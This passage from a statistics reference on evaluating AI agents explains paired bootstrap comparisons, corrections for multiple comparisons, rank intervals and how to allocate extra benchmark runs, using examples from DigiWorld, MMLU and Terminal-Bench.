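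The assumptions could be a particular problem for DigiWorld, because a bell curve on the log-odds scale may describe its mostly all-or-nothing results poorly. Arawjo also considers models of this family hard to fit to small evaluations, which is a reason for caution in the setting where the ICML paper finds them most useful. An analyst can check the fit by simulating results from the model and comparing them with the real ones, for example by counting the scenarios the agent always fails in each.

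### Matching the method to the design

None of the three simulation studies tested a cluster bootstrap with both small-sample corrections. The first is the correction for shrinkage described earlier, and the second widens the interval by the ratio of the t multiplier to 1.96. With 20 authors, the two together add the missing 10%, however many texts each author wrote. The corrected interval should perform much like the adjusted formulas, which did well in Anglin's test, but it still needs to be tested on skewed data.

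DigiWorld has 387 scenarios, so it is one of the designs with many units. As calculated earlier, its hierarchical interval should be only slightly wider than its cluster interval, provided the analyst draws whole configurations.

| Design | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Plain average, about 100 or more top-level units | Cluster bootstrap or the equivalent formula |
| Plain average, about 10 to 50 units | Formula with the t multiplier |
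| Success rate close to 0% or 100% | Wilson or Agresti–Coull interval with effective sample size and corrected degrees of freedom |
| Statistic with no simple formula, such as a trimmed mean | Cluster bootstrap with small-sample corrections, plus pseudo-counts if results are nearly uniform |
| Sparse or uneven data, or a need to estimate each layer's effects | Hierarchical Bayesian model, after checking its fit |
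| Fewer than about ten units | Formula with the t multiplier, or a claim limited to those units |

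## How can two agents be compared, and which extra runs help most?

The methods so far put an interval around one agent's score, but evaluators often want to know whether one agent is better than another. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a poor way to find out. If both agents attempt the same scenarios, resampling the difference between their scores usually gives a more precise answer and changes how much extra rollouts help. Worked numbers are this reference's own calculations unless a source is named.

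### Overlapping intervals don't show a tie

Suppose two agents score 41% and 46% on the simulated DigiWorld suite from earlier. Each score has a standard error of 2.32 points, so the 95% intervals run from about 36.5% to 45.5% and from 41.5% to 50.5%. The agents may still perform differently even though these intervals overlap.

Requiring two agents' intervals not to overlap is too strict a test, because both scores are unlikely to be off by their full margins of error in opposite directions. For intervals of this size, the gap would have to exceed 9.1 points, the sum of the two margins. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.32 = 3.28 points. The 95% interval for the difference then excludes zero when the gap is more than 6.4 points, which makes the difference statistically significant at the 5% level.

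Kalibera and Jones point out that the overlap check gives a false positive less than 1% of the time, rather than 5%, so it also misses many real differences. Longjohn and colleagues display 83.4% intervals instead, because a gap between two of those roughly corresponds to a significant difference at the 5% level. This works when the scores are independent and have similar standard errors, but they consider an interval for the difference itself more appropriate.

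If two correct 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, because the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

Two agents may still differ when the interval for their difference includes zero. An interval from −1 to 6 points, for example, is compatible with both a tie and a 6-point lead. To claim that two agents are practically equal, an evaluator should choose a tolerance in advance, such as ±2 points, and show that the whole interval lies within it.

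### The paired hierarchical bootstrap

The paired version changes the earlier algorithm in only a few places:

1. In each app, draw S_a scenarios with replacement, and use the same draw for both agents.
2. Within each drawn scenario, draw configurations with replacement, again the same ones for both agents.
3. For each drawn configuration, draw rollouts from the first agent's results, then separately from the second agent's.
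4. Compute both suite scores and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat many times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

The agents share scenarios and configurations, but their rollouts have no natural pairing, because the first agent's third attempt is no more related to the second agent's third attempt than to the second agent's first. If the agents ran the same scenarios under different configurations, the analyst can pair the scenarios and draw the configurations separately for each agent.

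Some comparisons have no shared layer. Kalibera and Jones compare an old and a new software system, each with its own builds, so their bootstrap resamples the two systems separately.

*CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, uses a simpler paired scheme. It resamples whole tasks, keeping each task's outcomes for all three models and all three attempts together. This is the cluster bootstrap applied to a difference. The paper repeats the analysis by resampling groups of related tasks, with nine task families for web work and twelve source games for game development.

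### How correlation narrows the interval

Pairing helps because a scenario that is hard for one agent is usually hard for the other. Let ρ be the correlation between the two agents' scenario effects, and suppose both sets of effects have variance σ_s². The variance of the difference between the effects is

σ_s² + σ_s² − 2ρσ_s² = 2(1 − ρ)σ_s²

If ρ is 1, a hard scenario lowers both scores equally and has no effect on the difference. The other terms of the variance formula simply double, provided that configuration effects are independent between the agents:

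Var(difference) = 2(1 − ρ)σ_s²/(AS) + 2σ_c²/(ASC) + 2σ_r²/(ASCR)

If the agents also tend to struggle with the same configurations, the middle term shrinks too.

For the simulated suite, with σ_s = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8, the scenario term is 2 × 0.2 × 0.0625/120 = 0.000208. Configurations and rollouts add 0.000034, so the variance is 0.000242 and the standard error is its square root, 1.56 points.

| Correlation of scenario effects | Standard error of the difference (points) | 95% margin (points) |
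|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.28 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.36 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.8 |

For the agents scoring 41% and 46%, a correlation of 0.8 gives an interval for the difference of about 1.9 to 8.1 points. This interval excludes zero, so the second agent is better even though the agents' separate intervals overlap. Without pairing, the evaluator would need more than four times as many scenarios for the same precision.

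A correlation this high seems realistic. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on 84 programming tasks in a game engine, calculates the smallest gap it could detect with 80% probability at the 5% significance level. For the median pair of models, this gap is 9.2 points with pairing and 18.3 without. If the two calculations differ only in the pairing, the correlation between the models' task results is about 0.75.

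The standard error of a difference can be small because it leaves out variation between tasks, rather than because the comparison is paired. Milletarì and Kundu compare a language model before and after extra training, on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. In banking, the scores are 47.9% and 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points, but the standard error of the 14.5-point gap is only 1.2. If every task had 20 attempts, noise between attempts would by itself produce a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the same calculation reproduces the published figure in the other four settings. The standard errors of the gaps therefore apparently omit the uncertainty from sampling new tasks, which the standard errors of the separate scores include. A paired interval for new tasks also has to include how much the gap varies from task to task.

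The choice of bootstrap matters more for differences than for single scores, because pairing removes much of the scenario variance that masks the repeated counting of rollout noise in single scores. With ρ = 0.8, the true standard error is 1.56 points. The full hierarchy gives 1.64 if it draws whole configurations and 1.90 if it draws each axis separately. The paired cluster bootstrap gives 1.46, which the usual small-sample correction raises to 1.56. The scheme in *CUA-SWE* with that correction is therefore the better choice for a plain difference in suite scores.

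### Claude, Gemini and GPT on DigiWorld

D'Oro and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 on DigiWorld in April 2026. Claude succeeded 45.7% of the time. Gemini's score was similar, its interval overlapped broadly with Claude's, and the researchers conclude that the difference is not statistically meaningful. GPT-5.4 scored clearly lower, and its interval did not overlap the other two.

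The conclusion about GPT-5.4 is sound if the intervals are wide enough, since non-overlap is a strict test. The conclusion about Claude and Gemini doesn't follow from the overlap. The paper describes its bootstrap for one model's score at a time and does not mention a paired version.

The paper describes its rollout counts inconsistently. If each scenario had 20 configurations with one rollout each, the earlier estimate for the full suite gives each score a margin of about 2.8 points, and the two intervals would overlap for any gap below 5.7 points. A paired interval with ρ = 0.8 would have a margin of only 2.2 points, so a 3-point lead would be significant even though the separate intervals overlapped by nearly half their width. Anyone with the raw results could check this quickly.

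### The expected-regret calculation

D'Oro and colleagues also try to measure what misleading intervals cost. They imagine someone who chooses between Claude and Gemini separately for each app and deploys whichever model an interval method declares significantly better. For each app,

expected regret = probability of choosing the worse model × true gap between the models

If the true gap between two models in an app is 10 points and the worse model looks better a fifth of the time, the expected regret is 2 points. The estimate of how often the worse model looks better comes from 500 simulations that split the data in half, using one configuration per scenario.

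The total expected regret is 9.8% with Wald intervals, which treat the rollouts as independent, and 6.0% with the hierarchical bootstrap. The whole 3.8-point reduction comes from three apps where only the Wald intervals show a significant difference.

This is useful evidence that overly narrow intervals lead to confident choices where the ranking is fragile. But the calculation counts no regret when the bootstrap withholds a verdict, so a method that never declared a winner would have zero regret. In practice, the user still has to deploy one of the models. If they pick the one with the higher observed score anyway, they gain nothing from the wider interval, and if they choose at random, they will probably do worse.

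The benefit is also easy to misread because the 3.8% seems to be a sum over 15 apps, which comes to about 0.25 points per app. D'Oro and colleagues compare the 3.8% with the gap between neighbouring frontier models on current benchmarks, but a benchmark score is an average.

A paired comparison might have found a clear winner in some of those three apps, so the calculation does not show that the data were too weak to choose a model in them.

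### Many comparisons at once

If two models were equally good in all 15 apps and the apps' errors were independent, comparing them with a separate 95% interval for each app would produce at least one false difference 54% of the time.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the chance of any false claim at 5%. It sorts the comparisons by p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equal. With 36 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. That comparison and all later ones count as not significant.

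*GraSP* combines Holm's method with a paired hierarchical bootstrap for six comparisons, two of which were near the boundary of significance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm's method to nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons, even if readers compare only adjacent models. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant, including GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1.3-point lead over Llama 3 8B. The library worked from published accuracies, so it presumably could not use pairing, which might have separated some of those models.

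Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, with at least five attempts per task. When the analyst resamples whole tasks, 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring ranks are small enough to be noise, and ranks 5 to 13 span only about five points. But 77% of all 325 pairs of agents differ significantly, so the leaderboard does separate most agents that are far apart. That figure uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false claims among the differences declared significant. Treating all 52,104 attempts as independent would make the confidence intervals about half as wide.

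### Intervals for ranks

These pairwise tests can be used to give each model a rank interval, which is a range of plausible positions. A model's best rank in that range is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. For example, if two of ten models are significantly better than a model and five are significantly worse, its rank interval is third to fifth.

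The result of a comparison depends on which layer of the data supplies the units for the tests. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 prompt wordings. When they treated every answer as a unit, each model had a single possible rank. When they averaged the same answers within each subject and treated subjects as the units, the rank intervals overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. The first analysis applies only to the questions and prompts tested, while the second allows for new subjects. Subjects were the main source of uncertainty, since using prompt wordings as units gave nearly the same clear ranking as using single answers.

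Bootstrap intervals for model ranks can be very unreliable when models are tied. Longjohn and colleagues suggest computing these intervals by ranking the models in every bootstrap replicate and taking percentiles of the ranks. In simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap rank intervals had 98% coverage without ties but only 66% with them, while intervals from pairwise tests had 98% coverage even with ties. A likely reason is that two equally good models share a range of ranks, but the resampled scores centre on the observed ones and so tend to favour whichever model happened to score higher. The paper also constructs a wider interval that predicts a model's rank on a single new task.

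For DigiWorld, the equivalent is to run a paired comparison for every two models, using scenarios as the units and weighting apps equally, and then apply Holm's correction. Three models require only three comparisons, so the correction reduces statistical power only a little.

### Where extra runs help most

An evaluator with money for more runs can add rollouts, configurations or scenarios. For claims about new scenarios, each scenario contributes a variance of

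σ_s² + σ_c²/C + σ_r²/(CR)

With 27 configurations and three rollouts of each, or 81 runs, the variance is 0.0625 + 0.0001 + 0.0020 = 0.0646. With 20 configurations run once each, it is 0.0706. Cutting the runs to about a quarter widens the interval by less than 5%, and using the saved runs on new scenarios makes it nearly half as wide as it was with 81 runs.

| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Total runs | Margin for one score (points) | Margin for a paired difference, ρ = 0.8 (points) |
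|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 27 configurations × 3 | 9,720 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 120 | 20 configurations × 1 | 2,400 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 120 | 1 configuration × 20 | 2,400 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 480 | 20 configurations × 1 | 9,600 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Total runs are counted per agent. Extra runs of the same scenarios help a paired comparison somewhat more than they help a single agent's score, because pairing removes scenario variance but not rollout noise.

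The second and third rows are almost the same only because, in these figures, nearly all the noise within a scenario comes from luck. In real DigiWorld configurations, the attempts almost always all succeeded or all failed. If repeated attempts always agreed, 20 attempts at one configuration would be no more informative than one attempt, and the margin in the third row would be 8.5 points. Running a new configuration each time is never worse in this model, but repeats are still useful for separating luck from configuration effects.

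If the claim is instead about the same suite, the scenarios are fixed, so only rollout noise matters and extra runs help most on tasks with unpredictable outcomes. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) runs a small pilot on every task, then uses Neyman allocation, which gives each task a number of runs proportional to the standard deviation of its outcomes. Suppose an agent always passes or always fails 80% of the tasks and has an even chance of passing each of the rest. If the evaluator knew this in advance, sending all runs to that 20% would cut the variance to a fifth of what it would be if the runs were spread evenly across all tasks.

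A pilot gives only a rough guide, since an agent with an even chance of success can still fail three times in a row. The analyst should also average the scenarios' success rates instead of pooling all the rollouts in an app, because pooling would give more weight to scenarios with extra runs.

More tasks won't help much if the uncertainty comes from a layer outside the benchmark. A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that shows it the task and carries out its actions. Hardy and colleagues analyzed 22 agent benchmarks and measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences, from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Where the main limitation was having few scaffolds, even unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of model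 rankings by less than 0.1. An evaluator who wants to compare models rather than model-scaffold combinations should spend the money on more scaffolds.

### When layers differ in cost

A new scenario costs more than another rollout, because somebody has to write it and check it. Kalibera and Jones give a rule for this trade-off. For two layers, the best number of runs per scenario is

n = √(c × variance within a scenario / variance between scenarios)

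where c is the extra cost of a new scenario, measured in runs. To see why, note that a scenario with n runs costs c + n and contributes a variance of σ_s² + w/n, where w is the variance of a single run within a scenario. For a fixed budget, the variance of the score is proportional to the product of the two, which is smallest when n² = cw/σ_s².

In their worked example, each new build of a program needs 10 warm-up measurements, and the variance is 12.7 within builds and 0.4 between them. The rule gives √(10 × 12.7/0.4) ≈ 17.8, which they round up to 18 measurements per build.

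For more layers, they apply the same rule to each pair of neighbouring layers, using the ratio of their costs. They estimate the variances from a pilot with perhaps 30 repetitions at each layer. If a layer's estimated variance is zero or negative, they drop that layer from the experiment.

DigiWorld resets the app before every rollout, so a new configuration should add almost no work, and the best choice under the rule is one rollout per configuration. The variance within a scenario is then 0.1625, and the best number of runs per scenario is n = √(2.6c), where c is the work needed to add a scenario, measured in rollouts. This gives about seven runs per scenario if c is 20, and 20 runs if c is about 150. Running each scenario 81 times is best only if c is about 2,500.

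Comparing two agents justifies more runs per agent than evaluating one alone, about 1.6 times as many for a paired difference with ρ = 0.8. However, designers can reuse a scenario for every later model, which spreads the cost of writing it and favours writing more scenarios. Once the scenarios exist, it is normally better to run all of them before repeating any.

### How many tasks does a decision need?

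Sometimes the evaluator can run only part of a benchmark. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (July 2026) replayed completed results from four public benchmarks to see when a partial run leads to the same decision as the full one.

The replay revealed tasks in random order. At each stage, it bootstrapped the paired differences between two agents and declared a winner only if at most 5% of the resamples put the other agent ahead. Otherwise, the comparison stayed unresolved. Huang called a share of tasks sufficient if wrong decisions were rare, the tasks covered every major group, and no more than 25% of comparisons stayed unresolved.

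| Benchmark | Sufficient share, any lead | Sufficient share, lead above 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | not reached by 95% | 35% |

No fixed share of tasks works for every benchmark. With a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the rule made few mistakes, but only because it left 94% of comparisons unresolved. Running the cheapest tasks first was also risky. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks made up only 12% of the cost but missed required groups every time, and some of the resulting decisions were wrong.

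The very high shares partly reflect the decision rule. An ordinary bootstrap treats the observed tasks as a sample from an infinite population, even when most of the benchmark has been observed. When only 5% remains unseen, its standard error is about four and a half times too large for predicting the full result. A rule that corrected for this would probably resolve more comparisons.

Huang's target is the score on the completed benchmark, so a lead of one task counts as a real difference. The study makes no claim about future tasks, and even the full benchmark may be too small to support a claim about new scenarios.

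Adding runs until a ranking looks clear raises the risk of a false claim, because every look at the results is another chance to be misled. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their rank intervals 200 times as results arrived. Between 30% and 51% of the simulated evaluations produced at least one false claim when they used methods designed for a single look at a 5% error rate.

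Their alternative keeps the error rate at 5% however often the evaluator looks. For every pair of models, it tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets on each new item that one model will outscore the other. If that model is not better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The method rules out an ordering of the models once the average winnings from bets against it reach 20 times the starting money. On a fixed benchmark, the evaluator must run the items in a random order chosen beforehand and use the same items for every model still in the comparison.

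The simpler option is to fix the number of scenarios and runs before starting, and to analyse the results once.
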